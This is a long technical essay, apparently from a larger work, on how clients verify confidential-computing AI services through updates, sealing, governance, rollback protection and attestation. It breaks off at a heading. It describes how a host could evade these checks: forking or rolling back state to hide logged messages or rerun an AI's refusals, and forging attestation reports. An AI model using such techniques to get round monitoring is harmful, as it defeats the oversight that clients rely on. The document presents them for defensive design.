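Renewable certificates keep the service running only while its measurement matches an approved one. Suppose that on day 20 somebody finds a bug that lets messages in an unusual format slip past the filter. The company fixes it, and the filter's measurement changes from 137 to 138. The security firm's review, tests and proof all concern 137, so the client has no evidence about 138 except the company's word. If the client keeps 137, the evidence still applies, but the filter still has a bug that is now publicly known.

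A hash that changed after harmful updates but not after harmless ones would require a general method for telling the two apart, which Rice's theorem rules out.

If a developer updates a system without recording which version is running, others may be unable to tell which version caused a problem or which one was meant to fix it. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, and regulators in several jurisdictions responded. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

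### The cost of an update every two weeks

Suppose the company has an update ready every 14 days, from day 14 through day 84. That makes six updates and seven versions in 90 days. The auditing firm audited the first version before the agreement began, and it needs 10 days to audit each new one.

If updates go live immediately, each new version except the last runs unaudited for 10 of its 14 days. The last version runs for only six days, all unaudited. The unaudited total is 5 × 10 + 6 = 56 days, or 62 percent of the agreement.

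If updates wait for the audit, no unaudited code runs, but each security fix arrives 10 days late. If every update contains a security fix, the service runs with a known flaw for the same 56 days. The fix from day 84 would not go live until day 94, after the agreement has ended.

Faster updates make the problem worse. If the company updated every week and each version went live immediately, the firm would never finish auditing one version before the next replaced it.

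### Identity by code and identity by signer

*Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes the two identities of an Intel SGX enclave. MRENCLAVE is a SHA-256 hash of a log of how the processor built the enclave. The log covers each memory page's contents, position and security settings, so changing any of these changes the hash. MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key of whoever signed the enclave, usually its developer, so all enclaves signed with the same key have the same MRSIGNER. The developer supplies a certificate that contains the expected MRENCLAVE. The processor checks the certificate's signature, compares the expected MRENCLAVE with the one it measured, and records MRSIGNER only if they match.

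The difference matters most for sealing, which means encrypting data so that only software with a given attested identity can decrypt it. The processor derives the sealing key from a secret in the chip and whichever of the two identities the enclave specifies. With MRENCLAVE, any update changes the key, so the new version cannot read the old data. With MRSIGNER, later versions from the same developer can read it.

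An older version with a known flaw should not be able to read data that its replacement has sealed. The signer-based key therefore also depends on a security version number, which the developer sets. An enclave can request keys for its own number or a lower one, but not a higher one.

The toy function from measured boot can also illustrate key derivation. Suppose the chip's secret is 500 and the hash of the company's signing key is 250. The code-based key for the original filter is the last three digits of 7 × 500 + 137, or 637. Using the signing key's hash instead of 137 gives 750. Applying the function again, to 750 and the security version number, gives 251 for version 1 and 252 for version 2.

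| Sealing key based on | Version 1 can get | Version 2 can get |
|---|---|---|
| Exact code | 637 | 638 |
| Signer and security version | 251 | 251 and 252 |

Version 2 uses key 251 to decrypt the old data, then encrypts it again with key 252, which version 1 cannot get. With a real derivation function, nobody could guess one key from another. Anati and colleagues stress that the security version number is different from the product's version number, and that several releases may share the same security version number. If the company fixes a flaw but forgets to raise that number, the flawed release can still read everything the new one seals.

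Signer identity makes updates convenient, and developers can easily choose it without thinking, because the simplified sealing function in Intel's developer kit uses it by default (Intel, 2016). Intel also presents signer identity as a way to share data between applications from one firm.

However, anyone who controls the signing key can produce a program that does something else, and the chip will give it the old data. If a report shows only the signer, the client therefore learns only that the signer chose to sign the loaded program. In the agreement the signer would be the company, so the client would again have to rely on the company's word, and also on its ability to protect the key from theft. Raising the security version number doesn't help, because whoever holds the key chooses the number.

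Confidential virtual machines offer a similar choice. On AMD SEV-SNP, the owner of a virtual machine can sign its expected measurement, and the attestation report then contains a hash of the signing key as well as the measurement itself. The client should require the measurement to match and treat the signer's identity as extra information.

### Layered device identity

The Trusted Computing Group has standardized a third approach, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which is common in small devices. Each layer of software gets a secret, which the layer below computes by combining its own secret with the upper layer's measurement. The lower layer passes on the result and makes its own secret inaccessible before the upper layer runs. Each layer also derives a key pair from its secret, and the layer below certifies the public key.

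With the toy function and a device secret of 500, the bootloader (412) gets the secret 912, the kernel (958) gets 342, and the filter (137) gets 531. When the filter's measurement changes to 138, its secret becomes 532, but the bootloader and the kernel keep theirs. A verifier can therefore see that the device, bootloader and kernel are the same and only the filter is new.

Changing one layer changes its secret and the secrets of every layer above it. If the kernel's measurement changes to 206, its secret becomes 590 and the original filter's becomes 267, although the filter is unchanged. Any data encrypted with the filter's old secret are lost unless somebody moved them first. An update to the lowest layer changes every key, including the one that identifies the device, so manufacturers try to keep that layer small and rarely change it.

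DICE shows what changed more precisely than a single hash does, but it does not show whether the change was good. Somebody still has to decide which new versions to accept.

### Who decides which updates are acceptable

The simplest policy is to freeze the code for the whole 90 days. All the evidence about the code still applies, and nobody can introduce a malicious update. This suits a short agreement and a small program backed by a proof, but flaws found during the freeze stay unfixed. The company also can't freeze everything, because the chip's firmware needs fixes too. Anati and colleagues recommend replacing a machine's attestation key whenever its firmware changes, so that the key reflects how trustworthy the current firmware is. Even with frozen software, the firm may have to accept new keys and firmware versions.

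At the other extreme, the client accepts whatever the company signs, as most ordinary software does. Fixes arrive on the day they are ready, and nobody has to maintain a list of hashes. The policy fails completely if the signer is dishonest, acts under pressure or loses its key.

Between these extremes, the firm can keep a list of approved measurements and add each new version after auditing it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) explains how to use such a list when a service runs on many machines. The verifier adds the new reference values before the rollout begins and accepts both versions until it ends. If the rollout succeeds, the verifier removes the old values. If it fails, the machines go back to the old version and the verifier removes the new values. Without this overlap, machines still waiting for the update would fail verification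 and the service could go down.

The overlap is a risk when the update fixes a security flaw, because a dishonest host can keep using the flawed version while it remains on the list. Gloria Z argues that once a firmware flaw has a fix, verifiers should immediately treat machines with earlier versions as insecure. The two recommendations are compatible if the length of the overlap depends on the reason for the update. The overlap could last a week for a cosmetic change and perhaps an hour for a fix to a bug that lets messages skip the filter. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that some rules require operators to fix serious flaws within a set time.

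A list also gives a lot of power to whoever can edit it. The agreement should give that power to the firm, and the company should have no way to add an entry.

### Voting on new code

Several parties can share the decision to accept an update. The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is Microsoft's open-source software for services that several organizations govern together. According to *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023), the members of a CCF service adopt a "constitution", a JavaScript program that defines the possible decisions and the votes each one needs. By default, more than half of the members must approve. To update the protected code, a member proposes adding its measurement to a table of trusted ones. When a new machine tries to join, the service checks the machine's measurement against that table.

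Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* illustrates the current procedure with a three-machine service. The members first register the new measurement. Operators then start three machines with the new code, and the members vote to trust them, so the service briefly has six. The operators then retire the old machines one by one, and the members remove the old measurement. The service cannot accept changes to its data for a few seconds while a new machine takes over as leader, but it can answer read-only requests throughout.

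Members sign their votes, and the service records them unencrypted in its ledger, so outsiders can later check who approved what. Each vote is a small program whose result can depend on the current state of the service. According to Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal*, the service reruns them all whenever a new vote arrives. When members approve new code, the default constitution cancels every other open proposal, presumably because members wrote their votes on those proposals with the old code in mind.

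If the company, the client and the firm were the three members, the company could not change the code alone. But it would need only one other member's approval, so it and the firm could approve an update over the client's objection. The constitution can protect the client by giving it a veto, but the client could then also block a fix the company urgently needs. A majority could also remove the veto if the constitution lets a majority amend it. If too many members lose their keys, nobody can approve anything, including security fixes.

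Voting is only as good as the members' knowledge. If the client approves whatever the firm recommends, two votes represent one judgement.

In CCF, an update can also leave the measurement unchanged. Members who write their application in JavaScript can replace it without the upgrade procedure, because the hardware measures only the program that runs the JavaScript. Such a change still needs approval under the constitution, but a verifier has to read the ledger as well as the measurement to detect it.

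The 2023 paper described the framework on Intel SGX, but version 5 was the last long-term release to support SGX, and current services run on AMD's confidential virtual machines. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* lists proposals for adding and removing trusted measurements on these machines. Since version 6, members also set the minimum firmware version for new machines, as Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide* describes. They can thus exclude a machine that runs approved software on outdated firmware.

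### Public logs and delays

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple lists every production release of the server software in an append-only public log, and the user's device sends its data only to servers whose measurements appear there. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, staff access can't be expanded while a server is running, for example by loading additional software, so such a change should require a new release.

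A log makes it hard to give one customer a special version. Gloria Z points out that without a log, a company could build a single release with a backdoor and use it only for the person it wants to spy on. With a log, the company must either list the release where everyone can see it or accept that devices will refuse to connect. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that make inspection fairly easy by letting people list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the software and run it on an ordinary Mac.

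A log records a bad update but does not stop it, so someone has to check the log. Inspection may also come late. Apple, as quoted in a forum post on the German technology site ComputerBase, commits to publishing each release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or once relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. Under a similar 90-day limit, the company in the example might not have to release even its first version for inspection until the agreement was over. The client should insist that each version be published before it goes live.

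Apple also commissioned Ernst & Young to examine the company's claims about the controls over its provisioning system between May 2025 and April 2026 (Apple, 2026). The examination concerns Apple's procedures, so it complements an inspection of the code but cannot replace it.

A delay between approval and activation gives people time to read the log and act on it. *Governance Operations*, documentation from Phala, a company that sells TEE hosting, describes such a delay. An administrator proposes adding a measurement to the approved list, and a set number of key holders, such as three of five, must sign. The change then waits in a public queue for a fixed time before anyone can activate it. A client who dislikes the change can object or move its data elsewhere. In CCF, Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* shows an accepted proposal taking effect immediately, so a member who loses the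 vote has no time to leave.

Nobody can skip Phala's delay, even in an emergency, because an exception would allow covert changes. But the same delay applies to removing a measurement, so a version with a known flaw stays on the list until the delay ends. It would be safer to delay additions and let removals take effect at once, because a removal can interrupt the service but can't introduce malicious code. The agreement would still need to limit who may order a removal, since a competitor or a careless administrator could shut the service down that way.

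The table compares how the six policies would handle two updates, both ready on day 20. One is an urgent fix, and the other is a malicious version that skips the filter. The vote needs two of three members, and the delay is seven days.

| Policy | Urgent fix | Malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen code | Never goes live | The client rejects it |
| Signer's discretion | Live on day 20 | Live on day 20, with valid reports |
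| List kept by the firm | Live on day 30, after the audit | Goes live only if the audit misses the problem |
| Vote | Live when two members approve | Goes live only if two members approve |
| Public log | Live on day 20 | Live on day 20, with a permanent record |
| Delayed activation | Live on day 27 | Live on day 27 unless somebody stops it |

The client can choose more than one. Lit Protocol's vendor documentation, *Upgrade Governance*, describes a system in which every upgrade requires two independent actions, so that no single party can change the code. The company in the example could list every version in a public log, and the firm could add versions to its approved list after the audit.

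For urgent fixes, the firm could spend one day reading only the lines that changed, then give a provisional approval that expires after nine days. The service would get each fix one day late instead of ten. If the firm did not finish the audit in time, or found a problem, the new version's certificates would lapse. The company might disguise a malicious change as an urgent fix, so provisional approval should be available only for changes small enough to understand in a day.

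### Passing secrets and duties to the next version

A new version usually needs something from the old one, such as stored customer data or the keys that decrypt them. Sealing by signer transfers these automatically, but any program the company signs can receive them. Sometimes it is better not to transfer a secret. Anati and colleagues give the example of a login credential that a flawed version may have exposed. Sealing it to the exact code keeps it from the new version, and the service provider can revoke it and issue another.

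Alternatively, the old version can request a report from the new version, check the measurement against an approved list, and send the secrets over an encrypted connection. The old version's measured code then contains the rule for the transfer, so the firm can review that rule during its audit. This works only while the old version is running and still trustworthy. An attacker who has already taken it over can send the secrets anywhere.

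The most flexible arrangement is a separate key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how it would release the key to an encrypted AI model:

1. The program in the TEE generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its report.
2. The key service verifies the report and checks that its policy permits this measurement.
3. The service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so only that program can decrypt it.

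An update then requires only a new line in the service's policy. But if the policy sits in an ordinary cloud account, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief who takes over the administrator's login could gain access to the model with a simple policy edit. They discuss running the key service on a separate machine or inside the TEE, which avoids this but takes much more engineering.

CCF spreads the responsibility among its members. A new machine receives the key to the encrypted ledger only after the service has verified its report. If most of the machines fail at once, the members can recover the key by combining shares. With three shares and a threshold of two, any two members can recover it, but one member alone learns nothing about it. The recovered service is deliberately given a new identity so that users know recent data may be missing.

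The old version still has a key after handing it to the new one. Members of a CCF service can change the ledger key after they retire machines, but the change protects only later entries. It is therefore best to transfer as few secrets as possible. In the agreement, each version can generate its own message-signing key, and the firm can stop renewing certificates for the old version's key.

An update doesn't automatically transfer the old version's duties, because the new version is a different program and has only the information it is given. The company may owe answers to requests the old version accepted, and it must keep the log continuous. As its last step, the old version could sign a handover record containing the new version's measurement, the number and hash of the last log entry, and a list of unfinished requests. The new version would not start without this record and would number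 its own log from the next entry. If the old version's last entry is 48,210 and the new log begins at 48,213, the client knows that two entries are missing.

If a crash prevents the old version from signing, the client can compare the new log with the entries it has already confirmed. The firm should then record the gap openly and certify the new version as a fresh start.

### Moving a running machine

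Cloud operators sometimes move a running virtual machine to other hardware, for instance to repair the original server. In this process, called live migration, the operator copies the memory to the new server, pauses the virtual machine briefly to copy the last changes, and resumes it there. Live migration isn't an update, because the software stays the same, but it does change the hardware that the attestation report is based on.

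A confidential virtual machine is harder to migrate because the host cannot read the memory it is supposed to copy. AMD SEV-SNP supports a migration agent, a separate confidential virtual machine that moves the first one and enforces rules about where it may go. The agent becomes part of the trusted computing base, so the firm has to audit it too. The owner decides at launch whether to permit an agent, and the attestation report identifies it.

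The virtual machine does not restart when it moves, so its launch measurement describes its start on different hardware. The new server may have older firmware with a known flaw or be missing from the client's list of the company's chips. A faulty or dishonest agent could also leave the original running, creating two copies with the same keys and history. Sealed data add a practical problem because, as Intel explains, an SGX sealing key is unique to one machine, so the enclave has to move its data some other way.

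To move a CCF service without copying a running program, its members add a new machine, verify its report and then retire the old one. A crashed machine cannot resume from its disk, because the data there may be out of date, so it has to rejoin with a new identity. For the 90-day agreement, the client should ask the company to forbid live migration in the launch settings and to replace machines in this way. Getting a new report from a known chip is worth a brief interruption.

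### When a changed AI is a new party

Updates to the filter are easy to recognize, but the AI behind it can also change when the company fine-tunes it (trains it further on new examples), rewrites its system prompt, or lets it store more memories of past conversations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend writing the program in the TEE as a general loader that can run many models. The audited program then stays the same when the model changes, so the attestation report shows the change only if measured code checks the model's hash.

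All three kinds of change can affect behavior in the same way. In the earlier toy model, a stranger who claims to work in finance and asks for the contract price gets a total of −4 + 3 = −1, so the AI refuses. Fine-tuning might raise the weight of the finance claim from 3 to 5. A new system prompt that tells the AI to help colleagues might add 2, and so might a stored memory that the stranger is an auditor. Each change brings the total to +1, so the AI reveals the price. The result for the client is the same whichever change the company regards as a new version.

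A company's obligations to a client should continue through every update to its AI, because otherwise the company could escape them by making a trivial change. The evidence for trusting the AI should carry over only if the update could not affect the promised behavior. Otherwise the company could earn the client's confidence with a careful system and then substitute a careless one. If the update could affect that behavior, the client should trust the AI no more than it would a new party until somebody has examined it.

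What counts as a new party therefore depends on the promise:

| Change | Promise to filter and log every message | Promise never to reveal the price |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Same party | New until retested |
| New system prompt | Same party | New until retested |
| Growing memory | Same party | Same only within limits that the tests covered |
| New filter code | New until reviewed | New if the filter is what keeps the price secret |
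| New tool for sending messages | New until reviewed | New until retested |

The "same party" entries assume that the model cannot bypass the filter. The law has begun to make similar distinctions. Ristea and Mavroudis report that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" of an AI system. The agreement needs a more precise definition, because the company and the client may disagree about what is substantial.

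Memory is the hardest case because it can change with every conversation, and nobody could review thousands of new states a day. The company could erase the memory after each session, or let the AI store only certain facts, such as a customer's language and time zone, and then test it with many combinations of those facts. If the AI may store anything, its possible memories have no such limit, so the evidence for a promise about what it will say weakens the longer it runs.

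People also change their minds, learn new things and forget old ones, yet their contracts still bind them. That is a good reason for the duties to continue after an update, but a weaker reason to keep relying on old evidence, because a person's character seldom changes overnight, whereas a company can fine-tune a model in an afternoon.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the firm approves any update that alters no more than 2 percent of the AI's answers to a fixed set of questions, and compares each version only with the one before it. After six updates, up to 12 percent of the answers may differ from those of the version the client originally accepted. The firm should also compare every version with the original and limit the total difference.

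To check the promise to filter and log, the firm can limit full audits to the filter, the logging code, the sending code and anything that could alter or bypass them. It still has to confirm that every other update does not affect these parts, which is much quicker if the machine measures them separately. If only two of the six updates affect these parts, and neither is the last, the client faces 20 days of unaudited code or late fixes instead of 56.

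## Preventing a return to earlier code or earlier state

After the company replaces filter 137 with 138, it still has a copy of 137 with a valid signature. It also has old copies of the service's data from routine backups. Running the old program again is a code rollback, and restoring the old data is a state rollback. Either can happen without leaving any sign in the attestation report.

Suppose the company restarts the service on day 40 with filter 137. The toy register then ends at 031, as it did on day one. If the security firm's list still contains 137, the report passes every check.

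Now suppose the company runs filter 138 on last week's data. The register still ends at 032, the right value for 138, because the hardware measures the program and not the database that the program opens later. Encrypting the data doesn't help, since the program wrote the old copy and can decrypt it normally. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) describes such data as correct but stale. A TEE can't prevent the substitution by itself, because its protection applies only while the program is running, as Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman point out in *TEE Is Not a Healer*.

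### What a rollback could undo

If the client accepts any program the company has signed, a code rollback can bring back a version from before the agreement, perhaps one with no filter.

The effect of a state rollback depends on what the service stores. Restoring last week's data deletes this week's log entries. If the agreement limits the AI to 500 messages a day to one supplier, and it has sent all 500 by noon, restoring the morning's count lets it send another 500. If the AI promised on day 12 not to contact a certain customer, restoring the database from day 11 erases the record of that promise.

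Rollback also lets somebody rerun a decision. In the earlier toy model, the AI reveals the contract price to a stranger 1.8 percent of the time. If the company limits each person to three attempts, a stranger has about a 5 percent chance of getting the price. Somebody who can roll back the count after every third attempt can keep asking until the AI reveals the price, which takes about 56 attempts on average.

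*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar program that allows ten guesses at a password and stores the count on disk. An attacker who changes the disk while the program is running may be caught, because the program can keep hashes of its data in protected memory. The attacker therefore crashes the program first, which erases that memory, and then restores the disk's earlier contents. When the program restarts, it cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary power failure.

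In a forking attack, two copies of the service continue from the same saved state. Suppose the company copies the disk on day 50, when the log ends at entry 61,000, and starts the service from it on two machines. Both run approved code, and both number their next entry 61,001. The company can show the client one machine's log and use the other machine for messages it wants to hide. A limit of 500 messages also becomes 1,000, because each copy keeps its own count. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a research blog on distributed computing, calls the copies "split brains". The attacker it describes cannot corrupt the program's execution but can return the program to an earlier state and feed it different inputs.

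State continuity rules out all these attacks. Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues (2023) define it in *RR* as never running an operation on stale state and never running an operation twice from the same state with different inputs. If an AI picks its words partly at random, the random numbers have to count as an input, because otherwise somebody could repeat the same question until the answer changed.

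### Keeping old code out

The firm can block an old filter by removing its measurement from the list. Firmware has many versions, so setting a minimum security version number is easier. The attestation report includes these numbers for the firmware, and the firm might reject any report with a number below 22.

This rule fails if flawed firmware can report a false version. AMD therefore derives the key that signs SEV-SNP reports, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers. One way to build such a key is with a chain of hashes. The chip starts with a value for the highest possible version and hashes it once for each step down to the current version. Firmware at version 20 receives only the value for version 20. It can hash that value to get the one for version 19, but it cannot reverse the hash to get the one for version 21.

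AMD's certificate for each key specifies the version. An attacker who breaks version 20 and steals its key can sign false reports, but the signatures match only the certificate for version 20, so the firm rejects them. But if the attacker obtains the chip's underlying secret, the version numbers offer no protection.

The firm's rules stop it from accepting old code but do not stop the machine from running it. A one-way hardware counter can block the old code on the machine itself. Some chips contain fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore, and each burnt fuse raises the lowest version that the chip will start. This protects even people who never look at an attestation report. The company could still run the old code on another chip with its fuses intact, so the firm also needs its list of the company's chips. Once the fuse is burnt, the chip cannot return to the earlier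 version, which is a serious drawback if the new one turns out to be faulty.

A vendor can revoke the certificate of a compromised key, but only verifiers with an up-to-date revocation list will reject that key. An attacker on the network could mount a rollback attack on the verifier itself by sending the firm last month's list, which still has a valid signature. Each list should have a number and an expiry date, and the firm should refuse any list with a lower number than the last one it accepted. The client should apply the same rule to the firm's list of approved measurements.

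### Monotonic counters

Version numbers cannot prevent a state rollback, because the code is current and only the data is old. The system needs a record, kept outside the disk, of which copy of the data is the latest. A monotonic counter can provide this because software can raise it but cannot lower or reset it. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The program hashes all its data, combines the hash with the counter's value, and signs the result. After a restart, it checks that the signed counter value matches the counter's current value.

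Suppose the counter is at 41 when the AI makes a promise. The program saves its data as record 42 and then raises the counter to 42. If the company later restores record 41, its number will not match the counter, and the program will not start.

If the machine crashes after saving record 42 but before raising the counter, the disk has record 42 while the counter is still at 41. An attacker could let the AI decide something, crash the machine before the counter moves, restart from record 41, and let the AI decide again. This would produce several records numbered 42 with different decisions, and the attacker could try to keep the most convenient one. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) prevents this by raising the counter twice during every recovery, here from 41 to 43, which makes all the leftover records numbered 42 useless.

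The program should also withhold its answer until the counter has increased. Otherwise an attacker could read the answer and, if they dislike it, crash the machine before the counter increases.

Memoir keeps a running hash of all the program's requests in the TPM's protected storage and adds each request before the program handles it. After a crash, the program can continue only with the last request added, and a deterministic program will give the same answer again. An AI would have to take its random numbers from a saved seed for this to work.

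Hardware counters are too slow for many services. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured 60 milliseconds for one increment of an Intel SGX counter, and a test program with that delay completed about 12 operations a second. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reached 13 increments a second. According to Dinis and colleagues, manufacturers slow the counters to stop an attacker from running one through all its values and back to the start.

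Counters also wear out. Suppose a counter lasts for a million increments and the AI service sends one message a second. Incrementing the counter for every message would wear it out in under 12 days. If the service instead collects messages and increments the counter every ten seconds, it needs 777,600 increments in 90 days, which is within the limit. Each message may then wait up to ten seconds, because the service must not release a message before the increment that covers it. *CRISP* (2024) uses a counter in a type of flash storage that lasts much longer and responds faster than the TPM and SGX counters.

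Burke and colleagues note that most recent TEEs, including Intel TDX and AMD's confidential virtual machines, lack the trusted counters that early SGX hardware included. A service running on one of these TEEs must instead use a TPM, another secure device or an outside counter service.

A counter stored in one machine also doesn't move with a program that migrates to another. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) deals with this by transferring the counter's value with the program's state and ending the process if the value does not load correctly. In the 90-day agreement, the client has asked the company to forbid live migration, but it still needs a way to replace a broken machine without losing the count.

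### Letting other machines remember

Several machines can remember the latest number for each other. ROTE, a system that Matetic and colleagues presented in 2017, keeps the counters in the memory of a group of enclaves. To tolerate f compromised machines and u unreachable ones, it needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines, and each update needs answers from f + u + 1 of them. With one compromised and one unreachable machine, this means four machines and three answers. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two machines, and at most one of those is compromised, so an honest machine always remembers the last update. On a local network, an update took only a millisecond or two.

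ROTE's counters don't wear out, but they are kept in memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. An attacker who resets every machine in the group at once can therefore erase the count. *Trust Management as a Service* notes that people consider ROTE less robust than hardware counters.

Dinis and colleagues let the machines, which they call replicas, keep their state on disk and assume that it may be old after a restart. Each replica runs in a TEE, so it follows its program correctly and can detect that it has restarted. It then marks its answers as suspicious until it has confirmed with enough other replicas that its state is current. The number of answers needed for a read depends on how many are suspicious.

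Let M be the largest number of replicas that an attacker might roll back, F the number that may be unreachable, and s the number of suspicious answers. The smallest system has

replicas = max(M, F) + F + 1

answers needed to write = max(M, F) + 1

answers needed to read = F + min(s, M) + 1

One of their examples has M = 4 and F = 2. This gives seven replicas, and each write must reach five of them.

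| Suspicious replicas | Answers needed to read | Replicas that may be silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 7 | 0 |

Suppose the service writes the number 42 to five of seven replicas, while the other two still have 41. If no replica has restarted, any three must include at least one with 42. Now suppose three of the five restart and the attacker rolls them back to 41. Only two replicas still have 42, and five have 41. A reader that collects five answers might see only 41, but six answers must include at least one 42. Since the service only ever increases the number, the reader takes the highest value.

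As the last column shows, a single silent replica can block all reading after four restarts, so an attacker who cannot roll back the count may still be able to stop the service. In the normal case, though, Dinis and colleagues measured 1.25 to 55 times the throughput of protocols that tolerate arbitrary misbehavior by replicas.

The guarantee also depends on who runs the replicas. Dinis and colleagues recommend setting M to at least the largest number of replicas that any one operator controls. For the 90-day agreement, the company could run four replicas, the security firm two and the client one. If the company ran all seven, it could roll them all back together, and the calculation above would no longer apply.

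Angel, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Nimble*, turned this idea into a cloud service. A small program in a TEE maintains an append-only ledger, and ordinary storage holds the data. An application records each new version of its state in the ledger and checks the ledger after a restart. Nimble runs copies of the small program on several machines and keeps working if a minority of them crash. The cloud provider can also replace the machines without weakening the protection. Angel and colleagues proved the core protocol correct with Dafny. Nimble handled tens of thousands of requests a second with delays under 3.2 milliseconds when it kept its data in memory, and several thousand a second with delays of 30 milliseconds when it used Microsoft's Azure Table storage.

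Developers have to change an application before it can use Nimble. This is awkward for confidential virtual machines, whose main attraction is that they run existing software unchanged. Rollbaccine avoids this by working underneath the file system, where it intercepts each disk write and copies it to backup machines. Applications already mark the writes that must survive a crash, so Rollbaccine waits for the backups only on those writes and copies the rest in the background. The overhead was at most 19 percent in most tests, but throughput overhead reached 71 percent for a simulated mail server, which forces data to disk very often.

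Nimble detects a rollback, while Rollbaccine also repairs it. Chu and colleagues explain that a system with detection alone never runs on stale data but may be unable to continue, so the attack can still shut it down. Even with repair, a program must save its state at the right time. If the password program doesn't force its count to disk before checking a guess, an attacker can crash it after the check but before the count is saved, and get another guess without rolling anything back.

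The message log takes less extra work to protect, because the program already waits for the client to confirm each entry. A copy that starts from an old state will send a second entry 61,001, and the client will detect the conflict. The confirmation should be a signature on the entry's number and hash, so that the company can't forge or reuse it. With many clients, each receives only some of the entries, so they have to compare records. The 2017 system with the "lightweight collective memory" works this way and was at least 96 times faster than the simulated hardware counter, though a counter detects an attack immediately. The client's records cover only what the service sends it, so usage counts and the AI's stored promises still need a counter or a group of replicas unless they are also logged.

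### When going back is the right repair

Operators sometimes have good reasons to roll back. A new version may crash repeatedly or corrupt its data, and restoring the last version that worked is the fastest repair. Burke and colleagues object that earlier defences treat every rollback as an attack and so prevent these repairs. A company that expects such emergencies may prefer not to use those defences.

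Letting an administrator bypass the counter would be dangerous, even if the administrator is honest. The administrator would have to choose the version to restore from a list of saved versions kept on the same untrusted storage. An attacker could supply an old list with its matching old signature, and the administrator might then restore a version that the company has since withdrawn.

Burke and colleagues built a system called REBOUND that records a rollback as a new step. Suppose the counter is at 60 and the service needs its data from step 52. REBOUND creates step 61 with the same content as step 52 and records where the content came from and why. The counter never goes down, so anybody who presents the original record 52 still fails the check. To withdraw a version, REBOUND adds a permanent marker, called a tombstone, that prevents later rollbacks to that version. One signed value covers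 the counter, the versions, the recovery points, the log and the tombstones, so an attacker cannot combine a current log with a list from before the withdrawal.

In tests with GitLab, a system for building and releasing software, REBOUND added less than a second to the build time of simple projects and less than 5 percent to that of complex ones. The delay is therefore a weak reason to leave rollbacks unrecorded.

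REBOUND, by Burke and colleagues, enforces a policy on who may order a rollback, but users write the policy. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account can still order any rollback the policy permits, and the log will show it only afterwards. The power to approve a rollback therefore shouldn't belong to one person or company.

In the 90-day agreement, the company could propose a rollback and the firm would have to approve it. The firm's approval should be enough for a return to earlier code, because the firm knows which versions it has audited and which have known flaws. If filter 138 fails and 137 still has its bug, the company can fix the bug in 137 and release the result as 139. This also works on chips with burnt fuses, because the version number rises. A return to earlier data should also require the client's approval, because those data include the company's obligations to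 the client. The voting rules in *Confidential Consortium Framework* could enforce these approval requirements.

Restoring an earlier copy of the data should not cancel what happened after that copy was made. Suppose a fault corrupts the database on day 40 and the parties agree to restore the copy from day 35. The service should then use the client's confirmed log to recover the log entries, usage counts and promises from the missing five days, and load them before it handles another request.

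## Judging the hardware under the report

Every check so far depends on the chip measuring correctly and on nobody else holding its signing key. Even if the security firm audits the filter, proves it correct, renews its certificates every hour and guards its data against rollback, the client still relies on reports signed by hardware in the company's own server room. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers forged such reports on server processors from both Intel and AMD, in some cases with less than $200 of equipment and in others with none.

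### What a forgery does to the evidence

An attacker who steals a chip's attestation key can use any computer to sign a report with any measurement and nonce. In the 90-day agreement, the company could extract the key from its own server, run an unfiltered service on an ordinary machine, and answer each of the firm's challenges with a report in which the toy register ends at 032, the right value for filter 138. The firm would accept each report because the certificates lead to the vendor, the nonce matches, and the measurement is the expected one.

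The theft also damages evidence that the firm already has. Suppose the firm learns on day 70 that the company could have extracted the key at any time since day 30. The firm recorded when each report arrived, and nobody could have forged those that came before day 30, so they still count. The 960 hourly reports since then no longer count as evidence, even if all of them were genuine, because forged ones would have looked the same. If the company now produces an old report that it never sent, the firm should ignore it, because anyone with the key can put an old date on a forged report.

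An attacker may instead leave the key in the chip and change the value that the chip signs. The processor keeps a virtual machine's launch measurement encrypted in the server's memory. If somebody replaces it with the value the verifier expects, a genuine chip signs a false measurement with its own key. This works only on a machine that the attacker controls, and a fix to that machine can end it, whereas a stolen key keeps working until verifiers stop accepting it.

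The value of a report therefore depends on how likely a dishonest host is to be able to forge one. Suppose the client thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the company intends to cheat. An honest company always produces a valid report, and a cheating one succeeds with probability f. After a valid report, the probability that the company is cheating is

0.2f / (0.8 + 0.2f)

If f is 1 percent, the client's doubt falls from 20 percent to about 0.25 percent. If f is 50 percent, it falls only to 11 percent. If the company can always forge a report, the doubt stays at 20 percent.

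### Leaks and hijacked programs

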